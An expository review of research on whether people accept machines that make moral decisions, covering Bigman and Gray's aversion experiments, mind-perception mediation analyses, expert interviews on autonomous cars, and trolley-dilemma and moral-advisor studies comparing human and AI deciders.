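# Social Acceptance of Moral Machines and the Case for Giving Them Emotional and Cognitive Competence

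## What is the argument for giving moral machines emotions as well as rules?

Machine ethics is the study of how robots and computer programs might themselves behave ethically, as distinct from how people ought to build and use them. It developed in the 2000s between philosophy and computer science, and much of the early work was about which principles a machine should follow and how to program them. Some researchers argue that machines that make moral decisions also need emotional and cognitive abilities, because people will not accept a machine that settles moral questions coldly.

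In a common example from medicine, a patient refuses an antibiotic brought by a care robot, even though the drug will almost certainly cure an infection that would otherwise probably kill him. The machine ethicists Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson prepared a small humanoid robot called Nao for refusals of this kind. According to the trade news site AZoRobotics, Nao weighs the risk of a missed dose against the patient's autonomy. It backs off if the drug is only a painkiller, but if the patient cannot do without the drug, as with the antibiotic, it may insist or report him to a human overseer.

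*Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (Pontier and Hoorn, 2012) takes two cases from the medical ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock in which a patient refuses medication. One patient refuses out of an irrational fear. Perhaps a relative died shortly after taking some medicine, and he now believes that any medicine will kill him. The other refuses because of religious beliefs he has held for many years. The medical risk is the same. Buchanan and Brock think the carer should try again with the frightened man, because his choice is less than fully autonomous, but should accept the religious man's decision even though he will probably die as a result. A robot that considers only the risk treats both men alike, and so treats one of them wrongly. A robot that recognized the fear in the first man's face and asked him about it would have some chance of telling the two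 cases apart. It would probably also make a better second attempt, since it could talk about his relative's death as well as the dosage.

Pontier and Hoorn's own program reaches the ethicists' verdict on both men, but it does not have to find out why they are refusing. The researchers give it a number for how well each option respects the patient's autonomy (accepting the refusal scores 0.5 for the frightened man and 1 for the believer). They take those numbers from Buchanan and Brock's analysis, so a human had already worked out why each man was refusing.

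### Principles, cases and what they leave out

The robot in these cases is an artificial moral agent, a machine designed to take moral considerations into account when it decides or acts. The word "agent" does not imply here that the machine is conscious or responsible for what it does. The Andersons, in their part of Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, say that ethical machines lack the qualities that let us hold people morally responsible. They consider this good because the blame then stays with the designers and builders. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) find the word "agent" troublesome enough to avoid, and call the 48 systems they surveyed in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* "ethical machines" throughout.

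The philosopher James Moor's scale of ethical agency helps classify such machines. An aircraft autopilot is only an implicit ethical agent, because its makers designed it for safety. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical knowledge to make decisions. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgments and has consciousness and free will, so on Moor's account adult humans are the only clear examples. Most of the argument about emotion concerns explicit agents.

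There are two classic ways to build a moral machine. Tolmeijer and colleagues trace the division to *Artificial morality* (2005), a paper by Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach, which gives the field the modest goal of designing machines that act as if they were moral agents. In top-down design, the engineer starts from a theory or a set of rules (Kant's categorical imperative, utilitarianism, the Ten Commandments, Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics), works out what a computer would need to apply it, and writes the algorithms accordingly. In bottom-up design, the machine learns from experience or examples, as a child might, without being given explicit rules. Pontier and Hoorn describe a neural network by Marcello Guarini that trained on dilemmas with known answers and then gave plausible answers to new ones. One hybrid, an earlier program by the Andersons and a colleague, started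 from a philosopher's list of duties and learned from example cases which duty should take priority when they conflict.

Each route has known problems. Wallach points out in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that Asimov's own stories are largely about his laws going wrong, for instance when two people give a robot conflicting orders. Utilitarianism is harder to compute than it looks, because adding up the benefits of an action takes extensive knowledge of the world and of human psychology. A system that learns moral judgments from the web also picks up people's misbehaviour, as Pontier and Hoorn observe of one such project. Wallach made a more basic complaint in 2009, that the learning algorithms of the day could not match a very young child. Language models, which have learned from an enormous body of human writing, including moral argument, have since made that complaint outdated.

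In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach and Allen argue that principles and learning will not be enough, even in combination. A machine will also need "supra-rational" faculties, meaning mental faculties beyond the ability to reason. Wallach's examples are emotions, consciousness, social skill and having a body in the world. Wallach (2007) defines sociability as the ability to recognise social cues and respond with cues that other people understand. He defines a theory of mind as the ability to recognise that others have their own beliefs and intentions, which may differ from one's own. The care robot needs a theory of mind to represent the patient's belief that the pill will kill him when everything in its own database indicates otherwise.

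Wallach, Franklin and Allen write in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* that even machines that follow strict duties or maximise utility "may require emotional intelligence". They do not argue the point at length, but the two patients suggest how the reasoning could go. A machine with a duty to respect free choices has to assess whether a choice is free, which fear can affect, and a machine that maximises well-being has to assess how frightened the man is, because his fear affects his well-being.

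For a simple robot, designers could perhaps just add a rule about fear. A Yale Scientific article on Wallach's ideas uses the same example of a patient refusing medication and grants that designers can foresee it and program the response directly. This becomes harder when machines act more independently and in more varied surroundings, because designers can no longer predict what will come up.

### The argument in four steps

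Wallach and Allen's claim is about deciding well: a machine without these faculties would misjudge cases. The argument from social acceptance is a different one, because it turns on what other people make of the machine. A clear statement of it comes from Kušić and Nurkić (2019), in *Artificial Morality*. The authors, a psychologist and a philosopher at the University of Belgrade, divide the field into three problems: whether a machine can be a moral agent at all, whether society will accept it, and how engineers should build it. Under the heading of acceptance they ask what machines need if people are to *perceive* them as moral. They then report suggestions that "cold moral machines" need additional emotional and cognitive competence. (Their word is "insinuations", so they may be keeping some distance from the idea.)

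Spelled out, the argument has four steps.

1. People reject machines that decide moral matters without feeling.
2. They do so because they see no full mind there.
3. Added emotional and cognitive abilities would change that.
4. Acceptance gained in this way is worth having.

The first three steps are claims about human psychology, which experiments can test, but step 4 is a claim about value, which no survey could settle. If people object to machine judges mainly because nobody can punish a machine, then step 2 is false, and a warmer machine would face the same objection. Step 3 might still be true if people took to an expressive robot simply because it was more pleasant to deal with. Somebody could accept all three psychological claims and still reject step 4, believing that a robot's show of concern deceives the patient.

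Public trust is one of the six reasons for building artificial moral agents that Poulsen and colleagues discuss, though they do not all endorse it. Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, give a more practical reason for wanting people to accept these machines. Machines often make better decisions than people do in areas such as medical diagnosis, and an aversion can shape policy even when it is misplaced, as the aversion to vaccines has. If the public rejects a machine that would save more patients than a doctor, more patients will die.

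Bigman and Gray's experiments are also a main source for steps 1 and 2, and the vocabulary of step 2 comes from their research tradition. Mind perception is psychologists' term for attributing mental capacities to another being, whether or not it has them. These attributions tend to fall along two dimensions. Agency is the perceived capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions. Someone who thinks a chess computer is planning its next ten moves sees agency in it. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel emotions and sensations. Someone who sees dread in the patient's face as the pill comes towards him is seeing experience. A "full mind" in step 2 has plenty of both.

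Kušić and Nurkić expect people to rate artificial intelligence high on agency and low on experience. Bigman and Gray agree that people see almost no experience in it, but they give it only some agency, less than an adult human has, because playing chess well does not amount to self-control or communication.

Bigman and Gray suggest that this second lack matters because ordinary people may sense a link between feeling and judging. In particular, people may regard empathy, in the sense of feeling pain on another's behalf, as part of sound moral judgment. The link isn't obvious, since psychologists usually connect experience with being on the receiving end of a moral act (people protect what they think can suffer), and making decisions seems to require only agency. Step 2 assumes that people see some such link, which is a separate question from whether moral judgment really depends on emotion.

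### What "adding emotion" can mean

Step 3 refers to emotional and cognitive abilities. Emotional competence is the ability to recognise, express and respond appropriately to emotions, and to let states that work like emotions guide decisions. Cognitive competence is the ability to notice what matters morally, understand other minds, weigh reasons, foresee consequences and explain a choice. The psychologist Bertram Malle and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz have a more detailed scheme. The care robot would need emotional competence to detect the patient's fear, and cognitive competence to work out that the fear makes his refusal less than fully autonomous.

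"Adding emotion" is the slipperier phrase, since at least four different things go by that name.

A robot recognises emotion when it detects, for example, from a face or voice that a patient is afraid. Wallach thought in 2007 that many early systems would not need emotions of their own, but that a robot caring for the elderly at home would have to read emotions and confusion on people's faces. He added that people might be uncomfortable around a machine that can do this.

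A robot expresses emotion when it lowers its voice or looks concerned. It could do this on a timer, without any information about how the patient feels.

A *functional emotion* is an internal state that guides behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not the machine feels anything. A care robot might have a variable that works like worry. It rises as the patient gets weaker, and past a certain level the robot drops its other errands and stays in the room. People watching need not know that the variable exists. In *Moral Coppélia*, Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues built a similar program. Simulated involvement with a person and distance from them influence its choices, alongside a calculation of moral duties.

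*Feeling* means that the robot's worry would be unpleasant for the robot. Some philosophers think moral agency requires feeling, and a machine could have the other three without it.

An engineer can supply any of the first three without the others, and they don't all serve the same purpose. Recognition would have helped with the frightened patient, perhaps with a functional emotion to give the discovery some weight in the decision. But step 3 depends on what onlookers see. They can't see recognition happening inside the machine, but everyone in the ward can see a concerned face, even if there is no recognition or emotion behind it. So the additions that improve a machine's decisions could differ from the ones that win people over.

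### Acceptance and acceptability

Acceptance is people's willingness to let a machine make or shape a moral decision. Acceptability is whether the machine deserves that willingness, whatever people think of it. People might widely accept a charming robot that talks patients into taking the wrong drug, and reject a brusque one with an excellent record. Steps 1 to 3 are about acceptance, while step 4 brings in acceptability. Psychologists do not always distinguish the two terms. When Bigman and Gray write of "increasing the acceptability" of machine decisions, they mean raising people's approval of them, which is acceptance as defined here.

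Some researchers measure acceptance by asking for ratings of permissibility. In Bigman and Gray's first study, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that it is appropriate for an autonomous computer program to make life-and-death driving decisions, that the program should be the one to make them, and that it should be forbidden from making them. Other researchers ask people to choose whether a human or a machine should decide, or observe whether people delegate their own decisions to a machine. Trust questionnaires are also common. For an artificial moral advisor, which gives moral advice but leaves the decision to a person, the natural measure is whether people use the advice.

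These measures can disagree. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues asked people about human and robot nurses whom a doctor orders to medicate a patient by force. They warn against confusing whether a robot should make such a decision with whether its decision was wrong. They compare the robot to a child. Most of us would say that many moral decisions shouldn't be left to a child, but if circumstances forced a child to make one and harm followed, we would probably judge the child leniently. Similarly, someone might believe that no robot should decide whether to override a patient's refusal, and still think the robot was right to disobey the doctor's order.

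## Do people reject machines that make moral decisions, and why?

The usual evidence that people object to machines making moral decisions comes from online experiments that Bigman and Gray (2018) ran with people in the United States and Canada. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small paid tasks, and paid them 20 or 30 cents a time. Each participant read a short text in which either a human or a machine makes life-or-death decisions or rules on a prisoner's parole, then rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for that human or machine to make the decision. About 120 people read each version, and nobody read both.

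In these experiments, "aversion" means only that people rate the machine lower than an adult human making the same decision. Someone can be averse to a machine in this sense without wanting it banned.

### Six experiments

Study 1 used a short text about driving. It stated that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that in a new car model either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make them. The driver scored 4.33 and the program 2.80. This difference of 1.6 standard deviations is very large by the standards of psychology, although 2.80 is only a little below the midpoint of the scale.

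In Study 2, which was about parole, participants saw a picture of either a supercomputer called CompNet or a state committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community members. The committee scored 3.42 and CompNet 1.80. The text may have biased the result somewhat against CompNet, because all participants read that parole decisions involve the convict's remorse and the emotional testimony of victims, the things a reader would least expect a supercomputer to be good at.

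Readers in both studies didn't know what the machine would decide, so they may have expected worse decisions from it. Bigman and Gray therefore told participants in the next four studies the outcome. In Study 3, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed for life. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents in time. Either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate, and Jason dies. The doctor scored 2.81 and HealthComp 1.91. In Study 4, a military drone over a crowded suburb of Baghdad spots a man who looks like a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or CompNet decides to fire a missile, which misses him and kills four children on their way to school. The colonel scored 2.97 and CompNet 1.69.

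Study 5 repeated the drone story with 485 people, half of whom read a version in which the missile kills the terrorist and only slightly injures a few bystanders. This successful ending raised the average rating from 2.37 to 3.08, but the gap between the colonel (3.53 across both endings) and CompNet (1.90) did not depend reliably on the ending. In Study 6, where Jason's operation succeeds and he regains control of his body, Dr. Jones scored 3.43 and HealthComp 2.71.

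So a machine that saved the child got about the same rating as a doctor whose patient died. The comparison is rough because the ratings come from two studies with slightly different wording, but it is evidence against the idea that people object only to bad results. People might still object because they doubt the machine's competence, since one good outcome is weak evidence of how often it gets things right. A reader could easily think HealthComp had been lucky.

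### How much of the gap runs through mind perception?

Participants also rated the decider's capacity for agency and experience, after they rated permissibility (or before, in the parole study). Most of the studies used three items for agency (communicating, thinking and planning) and three for experience (pain, happiness and fear). The parole study used six for each. Machines scored between 1.1 and 1.3 on experience, close to the scale's minimum, and between 2.3 and 2.7 on agency. Humans scored between 3.0 and 4.4 on both.

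Bigman and Gray then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect runs through something in between. Here the effect is the gap in permissibility between human and machine, and the things in between are perceived agency and perceived experience. The method needs two quantities for each of them. One, *a*, is how much lower people rate the machine than the human on that dimension. The other, *b*, is how much permissibility rises with each extra point on that dimension, among people who read about the same decider and gave it the same rating on the other dimension. The product *a × b* is the indirect effect. Whatever the indirect effects do not account for is the direct effect, *c′*:

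gap = (*a × b* for agency) + (*a × b* for experience) + *c′*

In Study 4, for example, participants rated CompNet 2.12 points lower than Colonel Jones on experience, and each additional point of experience was associated with a permissibility rating about 0.41 points higher. Multiplying the two gives about 0.86, so the difference in experience accounts for roughly two thirds of the total permissibility gap of 1.28. To test indirect effects like this one, the researchers drew 5,000 random resamples from their data and recalculated the product for each. They counted an effect as significant if the middle 95% of the results excluded zero.

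The table gives the results in points on the five-point scale. Bigman and Gray coded the machine as 1 and the human as −1, so their published coefficients are half as large. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Study | Gap | Through agency | Through experience | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: parole | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 3: operation fails | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.74 | −0.32 (not significant) |
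| 4: drone strike fails | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| 4 again, without the word "compassion" | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.16 (not significant) |
| 5: drone strike, both endings | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 6: operation succeeds | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.36 (not significant) | −0.30 (not significant) |

Perceived feeling has the larger share in most rows, which fits the idea that people object to cold machines. But perceived thinking has a significant share in every row, including the successful operation, where perceived feeling does not. If these figures can be taken at face value, a machine that seemed able to feel but not to think would close only part of the gap.

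The labels for agency and experience may be swapped in the parole row. As published, agency's share is more than four times that of experience, which would make the row the best evidence that thinking matters more. But in all the other studies the estimate for experience is the less precise of the two, as one would expect when nearly everyone gives the machine the minimum for experience and the scores vary little. In the parole study, the estimate for agency is less precise, with published standard errors of 0.13 for agency and 0.04 for experience. Swapping the labels would make the row look much like the other studies, so it seems safer to rest the case for thinking on the result for the successful operation.

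### Does a missing mind cause the aversion?

Bigman and Gray randomly assigned people to read about a human or a machine, so they can say that this difference caused the gap in permissibility. They did not randomly assign people's beliefs about whether HealthComp could think. Mediation analysis assumes that perceptions of mind come first and affect approval, but the data would look much the same if approval came first. A participant who already dislikes the idea of CompNet launching missiles might give it lower ratings on everything else, including its ability to think.

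People's ratings of a decider's mind seem to depend at least partly on how they feel about the decision. In Studies 3 to 6, participants rated permissibility before they rated the decider's mind. In Study 5, they attributed more mind to the same deciders when the strike succeeded (2.89) than when it failed (2.56), even though a successful strike does not increase a colonel's or a computer's capacity to plan or feel pain.

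A better test is to change the perceived mind directly, which Bigman and Gray did with a human. They told 485 people about a Colonel Jones who was high or low in agency (the capacity to think) and high or low in experience (the capacity to feel). Permissibility ratings were 3.27 for high agency and 2.71 for low agency, and 3.24 for high experience and 2.76 for low experience. This is good evidence that both capacities matter when people judge who may decide. But each moved the rating by only about half a point, whereas the colonel and CompNet were 1.63 points apart in Study 5. Perhaps a short description cannot make a man seem as mindless as a computer, or perhaps people have other objections to computers. When Bigman and Gray tried something similar with a machine, giving HealthComp an emotional voice, permissibility did not rise significantly.

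In Studies 3, 4 and 5, the text described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the human as having a great capacity for it, which may have suggested the objection to participants. Bigman and Gray therefore repeated Study 4 with 243 new participants and left out both descriptions. CompNet scored 1.65 and Colonel Jones 2.77, so the aversion doesn't depend on that wording. Even without the descriptions, participants rated CompNet only 1.08 for experience.

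However, the phrase may have affected the *reasons* for the aversion. Without it, the share of the gap explained by experience fell from 0.86 to 0.54, and the share explained by agency doubled. The two surgery studies show a similar pattern. Experience accounted for 0.74 of a point when the text mentioned compassion and 0.36 when it did not, although the ending of the story also changed. These estimates are imprecise and their ranges overlap, so at most they suggest that a machine's lack of feeling explains less of the aversion when the text doesn't mention feeling.

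It is also unclear whether morality has much to do with this rejection. Psychologists have long known about algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person or better. None of the six studies included a decision without moral stakes for comparison, and Bigman and Gray acknowledge that people might show the same aversion there. They also note that their participants were judging other people's emergencies, and that people in other places, such as Japan, might respond differently.

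### What people say is missing

Mediation analysis can only identify explanations that researchers measured. Participants in these studies did not rate whether CompNet could be punished, or whether anyone could find out why it fired. Open-ended questions are better for discovering people's other reasons.

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 302 people explained their preferences in their own words. Some considered an AI that makes moral decisions, and the others considered one with the more modest job of moral compliance. In the decision-making group, 52% gave reasons that the researchers classed as the uniqueness of moral situations, meaning that such situations are emotional, subjective and complex, and so need a human. Only 33% of the compliance group gave such reasons. Because this category combines emotion with complexity, we can't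 assume that all of the 52% wanted a machine that feels. Some people also saw the machine's lack of ulterior motives as an advantage (18% in the decision-making group and 35% in the compliance group).

*'That's just weird'* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2025) gives the fullest account of people's reasons. Between March 2022 and July 2023, their team interviewed 46 experts on autonomous vehicles about how a car deciding to kill someone differs from a human doing so. Most had worked directly on developing such cars, and three were regulators.

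Several participants said that the car lacks something like feeling. One mentioned "gut feeling, emotion, or empathy", and another said that people clearly have a moral compass. The participant who supplied the paper's title distrusted the car because he or she doubted it would ever have human-like moral intuition, but also found the idea of a car with a moral compass "just weird". Giving the car moral feelings may not make it more acceptable to someone who thinks this way.

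Other objections had less to do with feeling. One engineer thought something would be lost if every car running the same algorithm made the same choice in a dilemma where human drivers would make different ones. An emotional component wouldn't obviously help, since every car in the fleet would presumably have the same one. Six experts worried that nobody can trace how the car reached its decision. At least two said they would prefer the machine if they could follow its reasoning or knew in advance how it would act.

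Responsibility also came up often. Sixteen of the experts said that the car does not really decide, because the decision comes from its designers, its programming or its training data. Some wanted a human to approve the car's rules or be able to take over. Milford and colleagues point out that this view is hard to reconcile with the other complaints. If the programmers are deciding, it is odd to object that the decision lacks empathy, since programmers have empathy.

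Some experts preferred the car. One argued that a driver with half a second to react acts on reflex, so only the machine makes a real choice. Another thought a bereaved family might find a death easier to accept if there was no "face to blame". These interviews don't measure how common any of these views are among the public, and most of the experts worked in Europe or the United States. But the interviews did reveal complaints that ratings of pain and fear would never have captured.

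Surveys and experiments with ordinary people support some items on the list. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reviews evidence that Americans worry that machines miss nuance, and that patients avoid medical AI because they expect it to overlook what is unusual about them. People also complain that they cannot understand the AI's recommendations, but they overestimate how well they understand their doctor's.

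People may also overestimate how well humans perform. A representative sample of Germans guessed that human experts make mistakes 20–30% of the time when predicting whether someone will default on a loan or reoffend, which Bonnefon and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. The same Germans wanted machines to be wrong less than 10% of the time. Someone with these beliefs could reject a machine without having any view about whether it has feelings.

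Doubts about competence also appear in end-of-life care. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari, Francis and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 people, who approved less of an AI doctor's decisions about coma patients than of a human doctor's. The difference arose partly because people believed the AI was incompetent and partly because they believed it could not explain itself well. Both beliefs concern cognitive rather than emotional competence.

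### Fear and sympathy in driving dilemmas

The emotions of the people judging may matter, as well as the emotions they find missing in the machine. Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, studied the judges' emotions in two online experiments in China, with 254 and 269 participants. In both, a black car is hit from behind and sent out of control towards two pedestrians. In the first experiment it can swerve and kill one other pedestrian instead. In the second it can swerve off a cliff, which kills its own driver. Either an experienced driver or a driving system makes the decision, and participants were told that the two drive equally well. Participants rated permissibility, learned what the decider did, rated how strongly they felt ten moral emotions, and then rated permissibility again.

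People rated the human higher in both experiments, by 3.52 to 2.72 in the first and 3.75 to 2.46 in the second. These are averages of the ratings before and after people learned the outcome.

Only two of the ten emotions differed in the same direction in both experiments. When the system decided, people felt more fear (3.81 against 3.44, then 3.61 against 3.21) and less sympathy (3.81 against 4.18, then 3.06 against 3.76). They were angrier at the system only in the first experiment and more disgusted only in the second. With ten emotions tested twice, differences that appear only once could easily be due to chance. Contempt, gratitude, elevation (the uplift of seeing someone behave well) and pride showed no overall difference in either experiment.

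Dong and colleagues conclude that moral machines need emotional intelligence, but they never varied how emotionally capable the system was, so their data don't show that this would help. They themselves suggest that people may be afraid because the car might sacrifice them for the greater good, and a car could cause that fear whether or not it had feelings. Sympathy for the system may also be lower in the cliff story simply because Mr. Y gives up his own life when he steers off the cliff, whereas the system is not the victim of its decision.

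The cliff story also shows how much the preference for a human depends on what people expect the human to do. Before participants knew the outcome, they rated Mr. Y at 4.00 and the system at 2.27. Among those who then learned that the decider had stayed on the road, killing the two pedestrians and saving the driver, Mr. Y's rating fell from 4.03 to 2.92, while the system's rose from 2.24 to 2.77. The gap almost disappeared, mostly because people thought less of Mr. Y.

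Participants also rated the decider's "moral agency", which in this study means roughly the capacity to consider right and wrong, a narrower sense than agency in mind perception. Mr. Y scored 4.34 if he sacrificed himself and 2.68 if he saved himself, although the story introduced him in the same words both times. People seem to judge what kind of mind a decider has partly by whether they like what it did, which strengthens the suspicion about Bigman and Gray's mediation results.

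### Has the aversion shrunk?

The aversion extends beyond the North American online workers studied in the 2010s. It also appeared in the Chinese driving experiments and in the euthanasia experiments, which researchers ran in Finland, Czechia and Great Britain, according to the University of Turku's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans*. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally said they trusted human moral advisors more than artificial ones, but they still tended to shift their own moral judgments towards the AI's advice.

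It is much harder to tell whether the aversion has weakened, because these studies used different stories and questions. The closest comparison is between the driving stories, where the gap was 1.53 points in Bigman and Gray's Study 1 and 0.80 and 1.29 in the two experiments in China. This apparent decline over seven years is smaller than the difference within the cliff story, where the gap was 1.73 before people knew the outcome and 0.85 afterwards.

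Differences between countries are also large. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed how willing 30,994 people in 35 countries were to hand socially important roles to AI, and found that national baselines differed by nearly 30 percentage points even after adjusting for people's attitudes and circumstances. The questions covered roles such as doctor, teacher and companion rather than moral decisions in particular. People were most willing to give AI the role of companion. This counts slightly against the view that people keep machines out of a role because machines can't feel, although a bad companion may seem less dangerous than a bad doctor.

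Some evidence suggests that people are more accepting when they actually have a decision to hand over. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) present their two experiments, with 5,639 participants, as a contrast to the general picture of scepticism about AI in moral matters.

People's perceptions of machines may also change. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that Americans who were more familiar with AI attributed more moral agency to it. This is only a correlation, and perhaps people who are impressed by AI use it more. But Bigman and Gray's studies measured agency by asking whether the machine could communicate, think and plan. HealthComp, described as a "statistics-based computer system", scored about 2.5. Someone who talks to a language model every day might well give that model a higher score. If so, the part of the aversion that comes from seeing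 machines as low in agency could shrink even if nobody gives them emotions. Researchers could test this by repeating the story of Jason's successful operation with a current language model in place of HealthComp.

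## Do people want a machine to follow rules, maximise benefits or choose as a person would?

A "cold" machine could be at fault for applying a rule rigidly, however bad the results, or for choosing the best overall result, however badly that treats someone. Philosophers call reasoning deontological when it starts from duties that hold even if breaking them would do more good, and utilitarian when it aims at the greatest total benefit.

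Two thought experiments separate these ways of reasoning. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone standing at a switch can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Both actions kill one person to save five. But the person on the side track dies as a side effect (the five would be just as safe if nobody were standing there), whereas the stranger's body is the means of saving them. Most people would flip the switch, but fewer would push. The psychologist Joshua Greene attributes this difference largely to an emotional reaction against pushing, and Pontier and colleagues simulated the difference in Moral Coppélia.

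A machine with a simple rule against killing would do nothing in either dilemma, and a machine that counts lives would act in both. Neither matches the usual human pattern. But a slightly more careful rule, against using a person as a means, matches it well, and a machine could follow that rule without any emotion.

### Do people expect robots to sacrifice one for many?

In 2015 Malle and colleagues published experiments on a trolley dilemma set in a mine. Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering and will crash into a wall. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. According to the summary by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, people found the sacrifice more permissible for the robot than for the human, and far fewer thought it wrong when the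 robot made it. They blamed the human much more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost equally for either.

The difference in permissibility has not held up well, which weakens what looked like evidence that people want machines to maximise benefits. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) put the same story to 1,002 American adults. 71.1% found it permissible for the repairman to divert the train, and the same share found it permissible for the robot. Slightly more people said that the robot *should* divert it (78.7% against 73.1%), but only about 250 people read each version, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. Chen and Xie also cite thirteen newer studies by Malle and colleagues, which found that people apply similar norms to humans and robots in such dilemmas.

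The difference in blame has held up better. In the thirteen studies, people blamed a human less than a robot for doing nothing, which Chen and Xie describe as empathy reducing the blame. Most of us can probably imagine being unable to pull the switch, but we may not extend the same understanding to a robot.

The identical figures of 71.1% don't contradict Bigman and Gray, who asked participants whether a machine should make the decision at all. In the mine scenario, the robot is already at the switch and somebody will die whatever it does.

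Zhang and colleagues compared the two classic dilemmas. In their first experiment, 195 undergraduates read that either a railway worker or an AI program had diverted the trolley or left it alone, and rated this behaviour on 100-point scales. They blamed the AI more than the worker (44 against 32) and considered its behaviour less moral (53 against 62), whichever choice it had made. Ratings of permissibility and wrongness did not differ reliably. In the second experiment, 194 students read the footbridge version. Their ratings depended heavily on the choice, with pushing the stranger scoring 38 for morality and standing by scoring 64, but did not differ reliably between the human and the AI. A third experiment, with both dilemmas, gave similar results.

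An earlier study by Scheutz and Malle also used a story in which one person's death is the means of saving four. Participants judged the sacrifice more wrong and more blameworthy than inaction, whether a robot or a human made the choice. But Chen and Xie cite a 2023 study by Chu and Liu in which more people thought a robot should make this kind of sacrifice than thought a human should. People may therefore be slightly more willing to have a robot make such a sacrifice, but still condemn it afterwards as much as they would a person.

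*AI in the Sky* offers one possible explanation for why people would blame machines and humans differently while holding them to similar norms. The study used a story about a drone strike. More than 80% of the participants in its comparison said that the agent should launch the missile, whether the agent was a human pilot or a machine, but they still blamed the two differently. The researchers think this is because people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure. For instance, a pilot can point to a chain of command, but people may not accept that excuse from a machine.

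Another explanation is that people judge machines mostly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. More than 80 earlier experiments led to this conclusion, and *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) followed it up. It found that people judged machines more like humans when they saw more agency in the machine, but not when they saw more experience in it. This counts against the idea that a machine has to seem to feel before people will judge it as they judge each other.

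People can also judge a machine by outcomes without wanting it to save the greatest number. In the eight experiments of *Innocence over utilitarianism*, with 3,752 participants, a rescuer must save either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who caused it. People judged a robot more favourably for saving the innocent person than for saving the two culpable ones. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, which describes the story as a marine rescue with two drunk people at fault, reports that a human lifeguard could make either choice without being judged more harshly. So people held the robot to a stricter standard than the lifeguard, and that standard was about who deserved rescue. Similarly, a study by Kneer and Viehoff, again cited by Chen and Xie, found that when resources were scarce, people were more likely to say that an AI should put fairness above total welfare than to say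 that a human should.

### The same advice from a human and a machine

An artificial moral advisor leaves the decision to a person, so people might mind it less than a machine that decides for itself. Myers and Everett (2025) tested this in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, using four studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom.

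In Study 1, 1,008 people each read two dilemmas with advice from either two human advisors or two AI ones. In one dilemma the sacrifice was a means of saving others, such as a parent smothering a crying baby to stop soldiers from finding a group of people in hiding. In the other it was a side effect, such as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with several patients into a room with one. Participants gave their own view before reading the advice, and about 70% favoured the sacrifice when it was a side effect and 42% when it was a means. The human and the AI gave the same verdict with the same justification, either that one should think about the greater good or that killing people is just wrong.

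People trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and were more inclined to blame someone who followed its advice. Still, they tended to rate its trustworthiness above the middle of the scale.

Agreeing with the AI did not fully solve the problem. People who agreed with a human advisor tended to expect to agree again on a different dilemma, but agreement with the AI did not carry over in the same way. Myers and Everett think people may regard an AI's good advice as a fluke, as readers may have done with HealthComp's successful operation.

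People also trusted advisors less for recommending a sacrifice as a means, and some of this distrust remained when Myers and Everett adjusted for whether participants agreed with the advice. When the sacrifice was a side effect, the raw ratings favoured the advisor who recommended it, as expected given that most people agreed. After the adjustment, people trusted the advisor who refused slightly more in these cases too.

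Study 2, with 1,030 people, added a gentler kind of utilitarian advice, which is to give strangers' interests the same weight as those of family and friends. In one story, a woman must choose between a planned week of building houses for charity and keeping her lonely mother company while she is housebound after an operation. Only 22% of participants favoured the utilitarian option in such stories. Participants had less trust in advisors who recommended it, but their disagreement with the advice explained this. When advisors recommended harming someone, disagreement again didn't fully explain the distrust.

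Neither study found a reliably larger penalty for utilitarian advice when the advisor was an AI. In Study 2, after the adjustment for agreement, the penalty for recommending harm was larger for human advisors. Myers and Everett suggest that machines might therefore be useful for raising options that a human advisor would be reluctant to mention. However, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* found that the preference for human advisors was stronger when the advice was utilitarian, and that people moved further towards an AI's advice when it was deontological. The British result may therefore not be typical of other countries.

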